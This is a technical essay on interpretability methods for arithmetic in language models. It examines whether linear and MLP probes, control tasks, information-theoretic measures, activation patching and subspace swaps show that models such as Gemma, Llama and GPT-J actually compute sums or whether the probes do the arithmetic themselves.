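The units digit of a sum is harder for every linear classifier. Suppose each operand's units digit adds its own vector to the hidden state, whatever those vectors are. Each of the classifier's scores is then a term for one digit plus a term for the other. Add up the score for 7 over the ten pairs of digits whose sum ends in 7 (0 and 7, 1 and 6, and so on). Each digit appears exactly once in each operand, so the total, S₇, is the same for the ten pairs whose sum ends in 2. Let S₂ be the corresponding total of the score for 2. If the classifier reads all the pairs ending in 7 correctly, S₇ must be greater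 than S₂. If it also reads all the pairs ending in 2 correctly, S₂ must be greater than S₇. Both can't be true, so no linear classifier can read all twenty pairs correctly from such a hidden state.

The classifier can therefore get at most one of the ten digits right every time, so it must get at least 9 of the 100 pairs wrong. It can get 75 right by placing the sum of the two units digits on a line and reading only totals from 5 to 14 correctly. If the digits are evenly distributed, accuracy above 91% from a linear classifier on the units digit is evidence that the model has done more than copy the operands. The same accuracy from an MLP probe is not, because three hidden neurons are enough for the probe to subtract 10 itself whenever the two digits add up to 10 or more.

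Yan's exact-sum experiment would fail this test even with a perfect score. The ten consecutive totals in each group occupy successive intervals on a line, so a linear classifier could tell them apart just by adding the operands.

### The operands in Gemma's fifth layer

Sun and colleagues considered the possibility that their probes were adding. To test it, they trained MLP probes to read the operands at layer 5 of Gemma's 26 layers:

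| | Hundreds digit | Tens digit | Units digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operand | 95.0% | 88.3% | 95.0% |
| Second operand | 98.3% | 99.6% | 100% |

Sun and colleagues concluded that the probes were probably not doing the arithmetic themselves, because a probe that could add should be able to read the answer as soon as it could read the operands. Instead, the probes read the answer accurately only in much deeper layers.

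The argument holds only if the operands can be read at the equals sign, where the answer probes took their input. Sun and colleagues do not restate the probe position for this experiment, but they generally probe at the equals sign, and the scores are consistent with that. Gemma has one token per digit, so a probe at a digit's own token should read that digit almost perfectly. A score of 88% suggests that attention had to move the digit from an earlier token to the probed one.

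If the operand probes' errors are independent, a probe that read the operands as accurately as they did and added them perfectly would get the hundreds digit right between 82% and 93% of the time. The low scores in early layers therefore rule out a probe that can add whenever the operands are readable, but not one that can add only in late layers, where the operands may be in a more convenient form. Gemma may also have computed column sums and carries by then, leaving the probe to combine them. Sun and colleagues' interpretation, that the probe refines partial information about the result, allows for this.

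Another explanation for the low scores at layer 5 is that 560 training sums were too few for a probe to learn addition from that layer. Each operand probe had to find only one digit and was trained on labels for that digit. A probe for the answer has to find several digits at once among 2,304 coordinates that also hold other information, and its labels give only the hundreds digit of the result.

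The missing control is to train the same probes on the same 560 sums using the operands alone, for instance the embeddings of the six digit tokens side by side. If these probes also reached 90%, the late-layer scores would be weak evidence that Gemma had computed the answer. A calculation suggests that they might. Imagine an input with a separate coordinate for each possible digit in each place. The best linear regression on the hundreds digit then outputs

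ŷ = (a + b)/100 − 0.5,

which rounds to the correct digit, apart from ties. With about 50 weights to fit and 560 random sums, chance variation would shift this output by about 0.1, and the rounded digit would be right a little over 90% of the time. Sun and colleagues' data might give a lower score, since half of their sums are ones that Gemma got wrong and these may lie closer to the boundaries. Even so, addition is an easy task for a probe that receives the operands in a clean form.

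Subtraction is better evidence that Gemma does at least part of the arithmetic. When Sun and colleagues mixed additions with subtractions, the linear classifier read the correct digit about as well as before. Raising b raises a + b but lowers a − b. If the hidden state contained only separate contributions from a, b and the operator, raising b would change the classifier's scores the same way for both operations. Gemma must therefore have combined the operator with the operands, at least by reversing the sign of b. The MLP probe could do this step itself, so its score on the mixed data is weaker evidence.

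Transfer between operations is an even stronger test. Juan and colleagues found that a probe trained on sums in Gemma 4 also worked well on differences. A probe that had learned to add the operands would output 130 for 91 − 39 instead of the correct 52.

### Giving the probe random labels

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a general way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that predicted each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so the probe had to memorise them word by word. They call the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task its selectivity.

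| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes perform almost equally well on the real task, but the large MLP is much better at memorising. Hewitt and Liang therefore suggest that an MLP's slight advantage may come from the probe rather than the model. Dropout, the usual way to limit such probes, did not reliably make them more selective.

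Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear classifier was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang think the first layer may make individual words easier to recognise, which helps a probe that memorises.

A comparable control for Sun and colleagues' sums would replace the addition table with a random one, giving each of the 36 possible pairs of hundreds digits a random result from 2 to 9. With 560 training sums, the probe would see each pair about 15 times. If the probe could learn this table, it could presumably learn to add as well, so its success on real sums would be weak evidence that Gemma had done the addition.

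However, a low control score would not rule out that a linear classifier is doing the addition itself. A linear classifier can add two operands with a few weights, but it cannot represent most random tables, because its scores are sums of separate terms for each operand. If it did all the adding itself, it would score high on the sums and low on the control, and so would look very selective. For sums, high selectivity therefore does not by itself show that the representation encodes the result, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as an indication that a representation genuinely encodes the property.

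A high control score can mislead in the other direction. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe reached 74% on a part-of-speech control task, only 20 points below its score on the real task. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the study, although another test had indicated the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether success on a control task must come from the probe alone. A hidden state that makes the word easy to identify also makes its random label easier to learn.

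A control's design determines which shortcut it can detect. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained MLP probes to find the answers to various tasks in language models' hidden states. One task was to name the colour of an object. In six models, the correct colour was among the probe's ten highest-scoring tokens 82–88% of the time. When he shuffled the colours among the objects and trained new probes of the same kind, they scored 88–99%. There are so few common colours that a probe can do this well by ignoring the object and listing the most frequent ones.

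Without the control, these results would have looked like successful decoding in all six models. The small quotients in division problems create a similar risk.

But Nadaf tested the probes on objects that were not in the training data, and a probe can predict a new object's shuffled label only from how common each label is. His control therefore detects guessing but barely tests whether the probe can compute. In his clearest positive result, a probe for the first letter of a word in Gemma 2 9B scored 91%, against 35% for the control, so it was not merely guessing common letters. But the control does not show whether Gemma had already extracted the letter or the probe worked it out from other information about the word.

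*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests whether its probes rely on a shortcut. The probes predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's chain of thought into another run will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. One control measures how well the probe can recognise positions by giving all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main results beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The equivalent control for arithmetic keeps the information about the operands fixed and varies only what the model could have computed from it.

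### Is the most accurate probe the best one?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that researchers should restrain their probes. They define the goal of probing as estimating mutual information, the number of bits that a hidden state R reveals about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the hidden state, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For eight equally common hundreds digits, H(T) is 3 bits. Nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly, but a probe that gives the correct label a probability p pays a cost of −log₂ p bits, and its average cost is never lower than H(T | R). Therefore

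I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − average cost of the probe.

A better probe has a lower loss and gives a tighter estimate of the information in the representation. On this view, a probe can learn the task only if the representation contains the necessary information, so asking whether the representation encodes the label or the probe has learned the task is a false dichotomy.

The argument is valid for mutual information, but in arithmetic, mutual information cannot show whether the model or the probe did the calculation. The operands determine the sum, so any hidden state from which both operands can be recovered exactly already contains all 3 bits about the sum's hundreds digit, and adding the operands cannot increase that amount. Pimentel and colleagues make the same point about language, where a model's vectors for a sentence contain no more information about its grammar than the sentence itself. They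 conclude that the field needs a more formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

They also propose a baseline called a control function, which removes part of the information in the hidden state so that the researcher can measure how much the estimate falls. Theirs removed each word's context and kept only its identity. BERT gave a higher estimate for parts of speech than this baseline in just five of the eleven languages they tested. For a sum, the corresponding baseline would keep only the operands. In theory the difference would then be exactly zero, so any measured difference would show only that one representation was easier for the probe to use than the other.

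Usable information is one way to define ease of extraction. It equals H(T) minus the average log loss of the best probe in a chosen family, such as linear classifiers. The formula is almost the same as Pimentel and colleagues' lower bound, but the limit on the probe is part of the definition. A layer that combines two operands can therefore create usable information about the answer, even though the mutual information stays the same.

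Kim and Kim (2026) apply this idea, which they credit to Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*. They probed PatchTST, a transformer that forecasts quantities such as electricity use. It divides a series of measurements into overlapping segments of 16 values and turns each segment into one token. The embedding is a linear map of these 16 values plus a term for position, so at that point the network has not squared any of the values or multiplied them together.

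Three of the labels require such operations: the variance of a segment, the average squared difference between its consecutive values, and its spectral entropy, which measures how evenly its variation is spread over frequencies. Each label has four classes, so guessing scores 25%. The table gives results for ETTm1, a data set of measurements from electrical transformers. The last two columns show the change in each probe's accuracy, in percentage points, across the network's first MLP layer.

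| Label | Linear classifier at the embedding | MLP probe at the embedding | Change, linear classifier | Change, MLP probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 38.9% | 99.0% | +34.5 | −0.2 |
| Squared step | 42.1% | 98.6% | +10.6 | −0.2 |
| Spectral entropy | 30.2% | 98.5% | +33.2 | −0.3 |

Here the MLP probe clearly did the calculation itself. Kim and Kim explain that it can undo the linear embedding, recover the 16 values and apply the formula, so its accuracy does not show where the network computes the variance. The linear classifier's improvement is more useful because it shows that the network's own MLP layer made the variance readable by a weighted sum. Kim and Kim chose linear probes because PatchTST also reads its final forecast through a linear map. Their random-label control could not have revealed that the MLP probe was doing the calculation. They drew a new label for each token,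 so the control scored near 25% by construction, and they note that it does not measure the probe's capacity.

The experiment also casts doubt on Sun and colleagues' reasoning about layer 5. Kim and Kim trained an MLP probe with 128 hidden neurons for 30,000 steps on batches of 32,768 examples, and it learned to calculate a variance. Sun and colleagues' MLP probe was four times as wide but had only 560 training sums. It may have failed to add at layer 5 because the data set was so small, and it might succeed there with several hundred thousand sums.

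The amount of data a probe needs can be used to score it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) scores a probe by the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. In one version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. As before, each label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave it.

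Sending the labels for 560 evenly distributed hundreds digits without a probe takes 3 bits each, or 1,680 bits. If a probe needs 300 examples before it predicts anything, those examples alone take 900 bits, compared with 150 bits for a probe that needs only 50. Two probes with the same final accuracy can therefore have very different description lengths, and the one that must first learn to add will usually have the longer one. The paper used an MLP probe with low selectivity under Hewitt and Liang's default settings and argues that description length does not require the tuning that selectivity does.

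Description length shares a weakness with selectivity. If the operands are in a clean linear form, a linear classifier needs few examples to learn to add them, so the description is short even if the model has not added anything. Usable information for linear probes can be high for the same reason. Both measures are more informative when a linear probe cannot compute the label from the operands, as with the units digit of a sum.

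### Numbers from word associations

When a model recalls a number instead of calculating it, there are no operands to use as a baseline, but a probe can still assemble the number from other information. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this with static word vectors, which summarise the words that tend to appear near each word. Each word's vector is the same in every context, and no network processes the name before the probe reads its vector.

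Barenholtz trained ridge regression probes to predict the year in which historical figures died. Probes on the hidden states of Llama-2-7B reached an R² of 0.78, compared with 0.42 to 0.57 for probes on the averaged word vectors of each name. He then used vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which still involve no computation in context but distinguish people who share a name. For the people who had such a vector, the article probes reached an R² of 0.80 and the Llama-2-7B probes reached 0.82, a difference within the margin of error.

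The regression can succeed without any stored date because people from the same period are associated with similar words. Each association shifts the estimate towards one century or another, and the weighted sum combines them into a year. The deaths span nearly 2,800 years, so a probe that recovered only the century would have an R² of almost 1. Within a century, none of the probes ordered people with any accuracy. The median absolute error was 84 years for Llama-2-7B and 109 years for the article vectors.

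The comparison somewhat favours the article vectors, because someone has already matched each one to the right person, whereas Llama-2-7B has only the name. Llama-2-7B also located places much more accurately, with a median error of about 760 kilometres, compared with 2,450 for the article vectors. Barenholtz therefore concludes only that successful decoding is not enough to show that language models have internal models of the world, not that they lack them.

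The same doubt applies to the birth years that Heinzerling and Inui read from Llama 2 13B. Their checks with random vectors and shuffled answers do not remove this doubt, because a probe on static vectors would pass both. Running the same regression on static vectors for the same people would show how much of the R² of 0.91 could come from word associations alone.

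## Does the model use what the probe reads?

A model can compute a number, leave it in the residual stream where a probe can read it, and never use it. Attention can copy a number to positions where no later step uses it. A direction affects a later layer only if that layer's weights read from it. Researchers fit a probe's weights to predict a label, without reference to the later layers, so an accurate probe may depend on a weighted sum that no layer computes.

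To test whether the model uses what a probe reads, researchers change a hidden state while the model runs and check whether the output changes as predicted. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, such as 5678 + 1234 and 9999 + 1234, and replace a hidden state in the first run with the one from the same layer and position in the second. If the answer moves towards that of the second prompt, later layers use something in that hidden state.

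*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* applies this test to four-digit sums in Mistral-7B. Probes could read the first operand at every later position in the prompt, including at ordinary words. But patching the non-number tokens, other than the prompt's last token, had almost no effect on the answer. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model stores the values at most positions without using them. The digit tokens still held the original number in these runs, so the model might use the copies at other positions if the original were missing.

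Patching the digit tokens themselves, at layer 8, changed the answer to 5678 + 1234 in a regular way:

| Patched from 9999 | Answer | Equivalent sum |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6912 | 5678 + 1234 |
| First digit | 10912 | 9678 + 1234 |
| Second digit | 7212 | 5978 + 1234 |
| Third digit | 6932 | 5698 + 1234 |
| Fourth digit | 6913 | 5679 + 1234 |
| All four digits | 11233 | 9999 + 1234 |

The result for the fourth digit matters for the regression probes, which read an operand's whole value from the hidden state at its last digit. The patched state at that position comes from a run in which the operand was 9999. If the model had used that value, the answer would have been 11233, but it rose by only 1. In this example, the model takes only the digit 9 from that position and does not use the whole value that a probe can read there. Zhu and colleagues also report that patching the last digit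 in early layers had a larger effect than this pattern predicts, which they could not explain.

### Adding the value direction

Zhu and colleagues' second test concerns the last token, where the answer forms. They took the weights w of the probe for the model's answer, scaled them to length 1 and added twice the result to the hidden state:

h′ = h + 2w/|w|.

They did this in six consecutive layers and repeated it for each new token. They counted any answer larger than the original as a success. In layers 14 to 19, the intervention succeeded on 73% of 1,000 questions. For 2936 + 3519, for example, it changed the answer from 6455 to 12515. The same intervention in layers 0 to 5 produced meaningless strings of letters, and in layers 25 to 30 it left the answer unchanged.

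Replacing the answer with an unrelated number of similar size would raise it about half the time, so the 73% should be compared with a baseline of about 50%. However, subtracting the vector lowered the answer, with a similar pattern of success across layers, which suggests that it matters whether the vector is added or subtracted.

This test asks only whether the answer goes up. When Zhu and colleagues tried to set an exact value, the model kept its original answer. They had used the shortest vector that changes the probe's output by a chosen amount δ:

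d = δw/|w|².

They suspect that such vectors push the hidden state out of the region it normally occupies. For example, suppose one coordinate contains n + z, where n is the number and z is unrelated information, and another contains z/10. The probe recovers n by subtracting ten times the second coordinate from the first, so w = (1, −10). The shortest vector that raises the probe's output by 1 is about (0.01, −0.10), but when n rises by 1, the hidden state moves by (1, 0). If the shortest vector is added, a later layer that computes the probe's exact weighted sum would register an increase of 1, but one that reads only the first coordinate would register an increase of about 0.01.

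The weights of an unpenalised regression usually point in a different direction from the one in which the hidden state moves as the number grows. On average, the hidden state moves along c, the list of covariances between each coordinate and the number, whereas the weights are Σ⁻¹c, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. The successful push had a fixed length of 2 regardless of how far it moved the probe's output, so it may have been much larger than the change needed to produce an exact new value.

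### Flipping a digit's circle

A circular representation of digits allows a more specific prediction. Opposite points on the circle are five digits apart, so moving the hidden state to the opposite point should add 5 to the digit, mod 10. For example, doing this to the tens digit of 375 should give 325.

Levy and Geva tested this at layer 3 of Llama 3 8B, using prompts such as "375 + 0 =" for the numbers from 0 to 999. Let p be the part of the hidden state along the two directions of a digit's circular probe. They removed p and put an enlarged copy back in reverse:

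h′ = h − p − 19p.

An ordinary flip would be h − 2p. The researchers enlarged the reversed part because the model might represent the number in several forms. They used a factor of 19, the largest they found at which the model still answered with a number.

| Flipped digit | Exactly the intended number | Close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% |
| Units | 15% | 50% |

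"Close" allows an error of about one step in the flipped digit. Levy and Geva compare the exact scores with 0.1%, the chance that a random number matches the intended one. A stricter baseline is an intervention that replaces the flipped digit with a random different one and leaves the other digits unchanged. It would be exactly right 11% of the time and close about 31% of the time. The exact scores hardly exceed these rates, but the close scores do. The units result is the most convincing, because being within 1 of the intended number nearly always requires the hundreds and tens digits to be unchanged.

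Levy and Geva also tried to steer the model to specific numbers along a linear regression direction, adapting Zhu and colleagues' method, and succeeded exactly in fewer than 1% of cases. This comparison favours the circle because the regression must pick out one number among a thousand on a single line, and regression probes read numbers only to within a few per cent. Levy and Geva also describe no search for a scaling factor for the regression direction. The low score shows that this direction does not set the exact number, but the model could still use it for rough size.

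Adding zero requires no real arithmetic, so the experiment mainly tests whether the digit circles affect how the model copies a number. Levy and Geva also acknowledge that other representations may exist or that some information may reach later positions before layer 3.

### Replacing a number with its helix

The interventions so far change one feature and leave the rest of the hidden state alone. In the GPT-J experiment described earlier, Kantamneni and Tegmark instead kept only the feature, replacing a wrong number's hidden state with the helix formula's version of the right number's hidden state. The table shows how much three fits of equal size raised the right answer's score, as a share of the rise produced by the right number's actual hidden state.

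| Task | Helix | Nine directions of greatest variance | Polynomial in a |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 83% | 39% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 83% | 96% | 83% |

For addition and subtraction, the helix preserves more than the nine directions, even though no other nine directions capture more of the variance. For division, the helix does no better than the polynomial, which has no waves. A quotient depends mainly on a number's size, so the waves may be less useful to the model for this task.

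Two further checks support the addition result. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to the numbers in random order, patching it in had no meaningful effect, so the formula is not so flexible that it would work with any labels. Removing the helix's dimensions from the hidden state also hurt addition about as much as removing the whole state. Together with the patching results, these checks are good evidence that the helix contains most of what GPT-J uses to represent an operand in addition. But the patching results measure how much the right answer's score rises, not how often it becomes the model's top choice.

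Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced how GPT-J adds. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices of a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into scores for the answer. At some layers, the nine-dimensional helix of the sum preserved more of the effect than the 27 directions of greatest variance. To combine two angles, a model could use the identity

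cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this calculation in GPT-J. The helix of the sum also had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

### Repairing embeddings and supplying answers

If a model uses the pattern that a probe detects, repairing damage to that pattern should reduce the model's errors. Kadlčík and colleagues tested this in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, where their sinusoidal probe misread the embeddings of four numbers: 0, 4, 977 and 999. They froze the probe and adjusted the four embeddings until these fitted its pattern. The model's error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% on additions involving these numbers and from 8.5% to 7.7% on multiplications.

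The model uses the same new embedding of 4 in 4 + 13 and 4 + 208, so this intervention does not give it the answer to any problem. The improvement therefore suggests that later layers benefit from the pattern. But Kadlčík and colleagues call the scale of the experiment anecdotal, and they do not compare the intervention with equally large changes that do not follow the pattern. Also, only 4.6% of this model's addition errors involved a misread operand, so misreading explains few of its mistakes.

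Štefánik and colleagues intervened on individual wrong answers. For every number y from 0 to 999, they adjusted a random vector e until their probe for the operation's result read it as y. When the model got a problem wrong, they mixed the vector for the correct answer into its hidden state:

h′ = αh + (1 − α)e.

The reported results use the best α in each setting, which corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and up to 42% of division errors across three models.

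Štefánik and colleagues present this as evidence that models depend on sinusoidal patterns for accuracy. However, they chose the vector e using the correct answer, so e already contains that answer. Correcting an error with e therefore does not show that the model would have multiplied correctly with cleaner sinusoidal patterns, or that it uses such patterns to multiply at all. The corrections do show that later layers can sometimes produce the right token from a vector built only to make the probe output the right answer. This would be unlikely if the model used none of the directions the probe reads.

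The intervention supplies the answer, so a vector that fully captured how the model encodes it should correct nearly every error. Correction rates of 30% and 42% are modest by that standard, especially since they come from the best α. The intervention also targeted upper layers, where any vector that raises the right token's score through the unembedding could correct errors, even if it contains no waves. A better test of whether the model uses what the probe reads would steer it towards a chosen wrong number on problems it normally solves and count how often it outputs that number.

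### Swapping parts of the hidden state

Juan and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Gemma4-12B-it. They used Distributed Alignment Search, a method that looks for directions by their effect on the output instead of by decoding a label. It takes the hidden states of two problems, the base and the donor, and swaps only the part that lies in a small subspace:

h′ = h_base + R(Rᵀh_donor − Rᵀh_base).

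The columns of R are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Training adjusts them, with the model frozen, until the swap makes the model answer the base problem with the donor's answer. On new pairs, swapping 22 of the 3,840 dimensions at layer 43 produced the donor's complete answer in about 70% to 86% of cases, depending on the operation and whether the problem appeared as text or as an image.

Juan and colleagues then asked how much of this control depends on the waves that probes detect. They ranked the directions by their alignment with the waves and swapped only the 11 most aligned. This recovered about 84% of the full effect in Llama 3.1 8B but only 23% in Gemma 4. Swapping the other 11 directions alone recovered 7% in Gemma, so most of the effect there requires both groups together. When Juan and colleagues steered the models directly along the waves, the intended number became the top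 prediction in 52% of cases in Llama. In Gemma it did so in about 5% of cases, which is chance level, even though the model's late layers contain a clear circle of units digits.

Linear probes could read the result at several positions before the end of the prompt, but interventions had the strongest effect at the last one. The directions differ between formats. Using a subspace found on text to intervene on the same operation in images, or the reverse, recovered 53.2% of the effect on average. Rotating and rescaling the changes before applying them raised this to 91.4%.

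An intervention can also make information look unused if the researcher checks the output too early. Swapping only the 13 directions that have no direct effect on the digit scores gave the donor's full answer in 3% to 6% of cases. But Gemma writes one digit at a time, so Juan and colleagues looked for an effect on the second digit. They took the other nine directions from one donor and the 13 from another. The two donors' answers had the same first digit, such as 52 and 57.

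| Source of the nine | Source of the 13 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 52 | 52 in 79.9% of cases |
| 52 | 57 | 57 in 69.2% of cases |
| 52 | an unrelated number | 57 in 8.9% of cases |

The 13 directions largely determine the second digit but barely change the first, so testing only the next token would not have revealed this effect. In a separate test, the researchers supplied the shared first digit, and the second donor's units digit became the model's top choice in 77.6% of cases.

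### When a causal test passes too easily

Swapping subspaces is an application of causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. The researcher chooses a map that translates hidden states into the algorithm's variables, changes one variable and translates the result back into hidden states. The network passes the test if its output always changes as it would in the algorithm. Most studies use linear maps, but the definition also allows nonlinear ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map is unrestricted, any neural network can be aligned with any algorithm under assumptions they consider reasonable, so passing the test reveals nothing about the network.

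Multiplication gives a simple illustration. Suppose a hidden state contains only the operands a and b, and a researcher claims that it contains their product. The map

(a, b) → (ab, b)

is nonlinear but reversible as long as b is not zero. For 6 × 8 it gives (48, 8). Replace the 48 with 72 from a donor problem, and translating back gives a = 9 and b = 8. Later layers multiply these and output 72, exactly as the claim predicts, although the model had not multiplied anything when the researcher intervened. The map did the multiplication, and reversing it found operands that fit the new product.

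An MLP probe can compute a product from the operands, as the previous section showed. If a researcher changes the hidden state for 6 × 8 until the probe reads 72, the change may simply turn the 6 into a 9. The model will then output 72, but this does not show that it had stored a product.

Li and colleagues intervened on Othello-GPT to change the disc colours that an MLP probe read. Nanda and colleagues found that the network represents discs linearly by owner. Changing a disc's owner also changes the colour that the probe reads, so the intervention could succeed even if the model does not use colour as such. Success with an MLP probe shows that the model uses something the probe depends on, but that may not be the property the probe is trained to predict.

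Restricting the map to linear functions rules out the trick with products, but a linear map can miss a nonlinear code. Sutter and colleagues argue that without this restriction, researchers have no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy, which is the dilemma in their title. They conclude that causal abstraction needs assumptions about how models encode information, which the causal test does not provide.

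Linear maps can also produce false successes. Suppose the hidden state for 17 + 15 contains both operands along separate lines of equal scale. Replacing only the component along the a + b direction with the one from a problem whose answer is 52 leaves the difference between the operands at 2, so they become 27 and 25. Later layers add them and output 52. The test passes even though the model had not yet computed the sum. Zhu and colleagues' push in layers 14 to 19 could also have raised an operand instead of the answer. This explanation is less likely for the 13 directions in Gemma 4, because Juan and colleagues found the same arrangement of numbers there when the model only had to repeat a number.

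Controls can reveal when a map is too flexible. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix had no meaningful effect when they fitted it to shuffled numbers, so its success depended on the real order. An intervention based on an MLP probe needs a similar check, such as repeating it with a deliberately wrong algorithm. If the output follows the wrong algorithm's predictions just as well, the result is little evidence of which algorithm the model uses.
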